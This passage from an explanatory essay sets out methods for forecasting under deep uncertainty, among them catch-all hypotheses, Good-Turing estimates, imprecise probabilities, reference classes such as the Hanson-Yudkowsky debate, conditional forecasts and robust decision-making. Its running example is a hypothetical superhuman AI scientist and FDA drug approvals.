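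Forecasters can allow for such gaps by giving some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list". Without one, evidence can only move probability between the outcomes already listed. Suppose a forecaster considers three equally likely futures, in which approvals stay flat, double or rise tenfold. In the second year, approvals fall to zero. The forecaster had given this a probability of one in 1,000 in the flat case and one in 10,000 in each of the other two. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, now raises the probability of the flat case from 33 to 83 per cent, although the evidence suggests that all three futures are wrong.

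Suppose the catch-all, "something else", has a starting probability of 10 per cent and each listed future has 30 per cent. To update these probabilities, the forecaster needs to know how likely a fall to zero would be if "something else" were true.

| Chance of a fall to zero under "something else" | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

No row of this table is the right one. A forecaster who assumes that "approvals will double" knows roughly what to expect each year, but "something else" covers many unstated possibilities, each with its own prediction. The probability of the evidence under "something else" is an average over all of these, and nobody can average over possibilities they haven't thought of.

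Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all for every other way the world might be. They prefer a more modest one, for the outcomes a particular person suspects they have left out. People can learn from experience when to suspect that they have missed something, and they should suspect it most in situations that are new or complicated. The arrival of a superhuman scientist would be both, so a forecaster has good reason to give the catch-all a lot of weight.

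A catch-all can also explain caution that might otherwise look irrational. Steele and Stefánsson's example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose a policy-maker expects the plan to bring an average gain of 10 units across the listed outcomes, which have a total probability of 90 per cent, and still rejects it. If she is maximising expected value, she must believe that the unlisted outcomes would bring an average loss of more than 90 units. Making this belief explicit lets others question it, but the calculation can't show whether it is justified.

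### Counting surprises of a new kind

If forecasters have a record of past surprises, they can estimate the probability of the catch-all with a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised while breaking codes in the Second World War. If the record contains N observations, and n₁ of them are of a kind seen only once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about n₁/N. For example, if 40 of 200 recorded surprises are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 40/200, or 0.2.

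This works because someone who had seen 199 of the 200 surprises in the record would find the remaining one new only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 40 of the 200. The method is unusually useful here because it doesn't require a list of the kinds that nobody has seen yet.

Estimating the chance of a surprise from past surprises requires that the next observation come from the same source as the earlier ones. A birdwatcher who has made 200 sightings in an English wood, with only two species seen exactly once, can estimate the chance that the next sighting will be a new species at about 1 per cent. If the birdwatcher then flies to Borneo, nearly every bird will be new, and the birdwatcher could not have predicted this from the English record. A record of surprises from human science might be just as poor a guide to the discoveries of a superhuman scientist.

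Even when the source stays the same, the record supports only a limited extrapolation. In 1956 Good and George Toulmin extended the method to estimate how many new kinds would appear in t times as many further observations:

n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …

where n₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, and so on. Suppose that 40 kinds appeared once, 20 twice and 10 three times. For another 200 observations, t is 1 and the first three terms are 40, −20 and 10, which suggests about 30 new kinds. For another 600, t is 3 and the terms are 120, −180 and 270. They grow and alternate in sign, so the estimate becomes useless. Statisticians have since found ways to extend the range somewhat, but they cannot extend it without limit.

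The answer also depends on how finely people sort the surprises. Few surprises are new if "a model did better than expected" counts as one kind, but almost all are new if every benchmark and every ability counts separately. The estimate doesn't measure how much a new kind of surprise would matter.

The method needs a record of surprises, so nobody can use it before the superhuman scientist arrives. A regulator could start this record on the first day. If most surprises in the first year were of kinds seen only once, it would be too early to trust any list of what the system might do next.

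### A single best guess or a range

These difficulties lead some philosophers to give up single probabilities. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, uses imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, one for each seemingly reasonable way of weighing the evidence. On this approach, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

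Suppose a policy gains 10 units in one possible future and loses 10 in another. A reasonable person might give the first future a probability of 0.8, for an expected gain of 6 units, or 0.2, for an expected loss of 6. If the evidence is not enough to choose between these probabilities, DiGiovanni concludes that the person should suspend judgment about the policy rather than average the two figures to zero, because weighting them equally would be another arbitrary choice.

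DiGiovanni adds that the outcomes people know about are a poor guide to the others, because people do not discover possibilities at random. They may notice mostly the ones that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make action look worthwhile. The known outcomes are then a biased sample, and nobody knows which way it is biased. If most known effects of a superhuman scientist are good, that could be because most of its effects are good or because its developers spent more time thinking of good ones.

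Some unknown effects may cancel out. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows how it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. DiGiovanni's cases are different because people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no agreed way to weigh them. In his example, research on controlling AI systems could lower the chance that AI permanently displaces human values by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1, for instance by making companies complacent. He made up these figures, but argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

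Defenders of a single best guess reply that people have to act, and that every choice implies a probability. Suppose a health ministry can pay £10 million to expand its capacity for drug trials, and the expansion will be worth £100 million if approvals surge and nothing otherwise. A ministry that weighs only the money will pay only if it thinks a surge is at least 10 per cent likely. Even if it refuses to name a figure, its decision will imply whether it considers the probability to be at least that high.

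This reply shows less than it seems to, because paying implies only that the probability is at least 10 per cent, and it could be 11 or 90. Only consistent answers to many such offers would reveal a single number. A ministry whose estimates range from 5 to 30 per cent would clearly pay if the price were below £5 million and refuse if it were above £30 million. Between those prices, it could decide on other grounds, such as a legal duty to patients, without pretending to know more than it does.

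But a wide enough range gives no guidance on anything important. Forecasters do better than chance on difficult political questions when they have to give exact figures, so a vague answer can leave out useful information. Nobody knows how much of that skill would carry over to a world with superhuman scientists. A forecaster can still reasonably report both a range and the figure they would bet on, so that readers can see how much of the figure is judgment.

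An essay contest held in August 2026 to test DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities but shows that they rule out more actions than they appear to. For example, suppose option A pays 10 only if approvals surge, option B pays 10 only if they do not, and option C always pays 4. Neither A nor B beats C at every probability, since A is worse when a surge is less than 40 per cent likely and B is worse when it is more than 60 per cent likely. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B gives an expected payment of 5 whatever the probability, so nobody has a reason to choose C.

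Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, would replace the yes-or-no test with degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If one action is worth between 2 and 10 and another between 0 and 4, the midpoints are 6 and 2, the half-widths are 4 and 2, and the first action is better to degree 4/6, or 0.67. Under this formula, a small change to one extreme estimate changes the result only slightly, whereas under DiGiovanni's rule it can turn a clear preference into no preference.

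The judges said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. One of the three judges was DiGiovanni, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument is right. His conclusion is also about the total effect of an action on everyone, over the whole future. He accepts that people can be precise enough for more local problems, and forecasting how many medicines the FDA will approve in five years' time is closer to those.

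### Choosing which past cases to compare

A forecaster can often predict well without a model by looking at what happened in similar cases, known as the reference class. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56. A student who had asked how long earlier theses took would probably have made a better forecast than one who worked through a detailed plan.

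In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether this method could work for advanced AI. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, which had brought the two great changes in the pace of economic growth. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 1,000 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Each change made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Because the gains from farming and industry had spread across many groups, Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread too, with no single project taking over.

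Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design was too unlike farming or industry for them to be a useful guide to its effects. He argued that past cases are a good guide when the new case is as similar to them as they are to one another, as with student theses. The closest precedent he saw was the evolution of human intelligence, in which a modest change to an ape's brain gave one species a huge advantage. He expected that a single AI project might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or hours. Hanson replied that people should prefer concepts already tested on many familiar cases to ones invented for an event nobody has seen.

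Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected fast change by ordinary standards, but they disagreed about who would control it, largely because they chose different comparisons. Hanson's reference class contains two transitions and Yudkowsky's contains one, far fewer than the hundreds of theses that make the method reliable for students.

The same problem affects the question about medicines. Human trials and review take about ten years for ordinary new drugs, so a forecast based on them would have very few of the system's discoveries reaching patients within five. But COVID-19 vaccines went from a published virus genome to emergency authorisation in 11 months during 2020, and someone who used them as the reference class could expect hundreds of new medicines within the five years.

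To choose between the reference classes, a forecaster has to ask why the vaccines were developed so quickly. Infections were common, so trials soon showed whether the vaccines worked. Governments paid for factories before the trials had finished, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Governments could do some of this for other medicines, but treatments for diseases that develop over years would still take years to test. A forecaster who reasons about causes in this way is building a model, and is using the reference class as evidence for it rather than as a substitute.

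*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) uses two comparisons to argue for wide margins of error. In one, AI resembles computer chips, where each generation helped engineers to design the next. In the other, it resembles the American space programme. NASA received 0.1 per cent of the federal budget in 1958. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then its share of the budget fell by half within five years. Someone who extrapolated in the 1960s would have expected people to settle on other planets.

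Chip sales funded better chips, while the Moon landings depended on taxpayers' continued support. Evidence that AI earns enough to fund its next generation, or does much of the work of building it, would therefore support the chip comparison. Carlini wrote that he would become more doubtful about rapid growth if nobody had trained a new generation of models on the outputs of the current one within a year or two. A comparison with such a condition is more useful than one that only supports an existing belief.

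### Bounds, conditions and results

A forecaster who cannot estimate a probability may still narrow the range of possible answers. By definition, a system far better than the best scientists could do at least as much as they could with the same laboratories and time. This sets a lower bound only on what the system could do, since people might not let it do the work or might not use the results.

Upper bounds are harder to find. Carlini points out that the laws of physics explain why no tower or hot-air balloon can reach the Moon, but that nobody has found a comparable law that limits language models. Bounds on particular outcomes are firmer. For example, a drug trial needs time to follow its patients. But regulators approve many medicines on short trials, so this doesn't rule out 500 approvals.

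Conditional forecasts give more information. They state what would follow if AI reached a particular level of ability, and leave the date to a separate forecast. People must be able to check whether the condition has been met. A forecaster could specify, for example, that 90 per cent of the medicines an AI system sends into human trials win approval, whereas "if AI becomes superintelligent" is too vague.

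According to the trade association BIO, of every 100 medicines that entered human trials in the United States from 2011 to 2020, about 52 passed the first stage, 15 passed the second and went on to the large final trials, and 8 won approval. If 90 per cent won approval instead, the FDA would approve about 11 times as many medicines, around 560 a year instead of 50. But at least 90 of every 100 medicines would then need final trials, instead of 15, so companies would have to run at least six times as many of the most expensive trials. On the normal timetable, most of the increase in approvals would also come after the fifth year.

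A 90 per cent success rate could therefore produce 500 approvals in the fifth year, but only if companies greatly expanded the final trials and finished all stages in about half the usual time. People can agree on this forecast even if they disagree about when such a system will arrive. It also gives researchers a reason to study hospitals, funding and regulators now. It does not predict whether these would expand in time, which might depend on whether the system arrived in two years or twenty.

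This forecast, like a forecast that Deep Blue will win, predicts a result but not how it will come about. It therefore cannot be used to predict side effects, which depend on how each medicine works.

### Plans that hold up and signs agreed in advance

People who cannot tell which future will happen can look for a plan that does tolerably well in many possible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed this approach, called robust decision-making, in the early 2000s. Analysts use a computer to test each plan in thousands of scenarios and look for the conditions under which it fails.

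One simple version compares plans by their regret, the difference between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best plan would have achieved in that scenario. This table gives made-up figures for the value of three plans to a health ministry.

| Plan | No surge | Surge of good medicines | Flood of faulty candidates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −60 | 100 |
| Build full trial capacity now | −40 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
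| Train staff and agree on how to expand | −10 | 70 | 10 | 30 |

The third plan is not the best in any scenario, but it is never more than 30 units worse than the best. A ministry could choose it without deciding how likely each scenario is. But a ministry that was confident of a surge would do better to build at once.

A plan that survives every listed scenario can still fail in one that nobody listed, which is the catch-all problem again. DiGiovanni describes two ways a plan that looks robust may not be. Its aim may turn out to be less valuable than people thought, or the plan may fail to achieve the aim or cause something worse. For example, a ministry's agreement to expand trials quickly might lead companies to submit candidates they had barely checked. Plans that people can reverse are safer in this respect, because people can stop when a problem appears, even if nobody foresaw it.

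People can also agree in advance on what would show that a forecast is wrong. Carlini suggests that anyone who believes language models have a fundamental limit should say now exactly where it is, and change their mind if a model passes it. Around 2021 he was fairly certain that training models to predict text could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs, and later admitted he was wrong.

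The wording of the line matters. Carlini thought generating new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier he could name, but noted that it was hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. When an AI system helps prove a new theorem, someone who had not settled on a wording beforehand can still object that the proof only combined known methods, or that a mathematician did the important part.

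A run of results outside the expected range can be a sign that a numerical forecasting model has stopped working. If a forecaster's 90 per cent ranges are accurate and the errors are independent, a result should come out above the range 5 per cent of the time. Three in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 cases, which would be a strong reason to abandon the model. But a forecaster who watches ten independent measures has a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one above its range even if nothing is wrong. The forecaster therefore has to decide in advance which measures count and how many misses are enough to abandon the model.

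Ord and colleagues recommend a related check for models of rare disasters. If a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can test those predictions against real events long before a disaster occurs. The check works only if the small accidents have the same causes as the disasters.

For the medicines, a natural sign of change would be the success rate in second-stage trials, which are the first real test of whether most treatments work. About 29 per cent of medicines pass this stage. If 15 of the system's first 30 candidates passed, that would be good evidence of a change, because the chance of at least 15 passing at the old rate is about 1 per cent. But these results normally arrive about six years after human trials begin, too late for a five-year forecast. First-stage results arrive after about two years, but those trials mainly test safety. An earlier sign would have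 to come from the laboratory, such as the system correctly predicting the results of experiments before anyone runs them. That would show that its model of biology had improved, but not how many patients would benefit by the fifth year.
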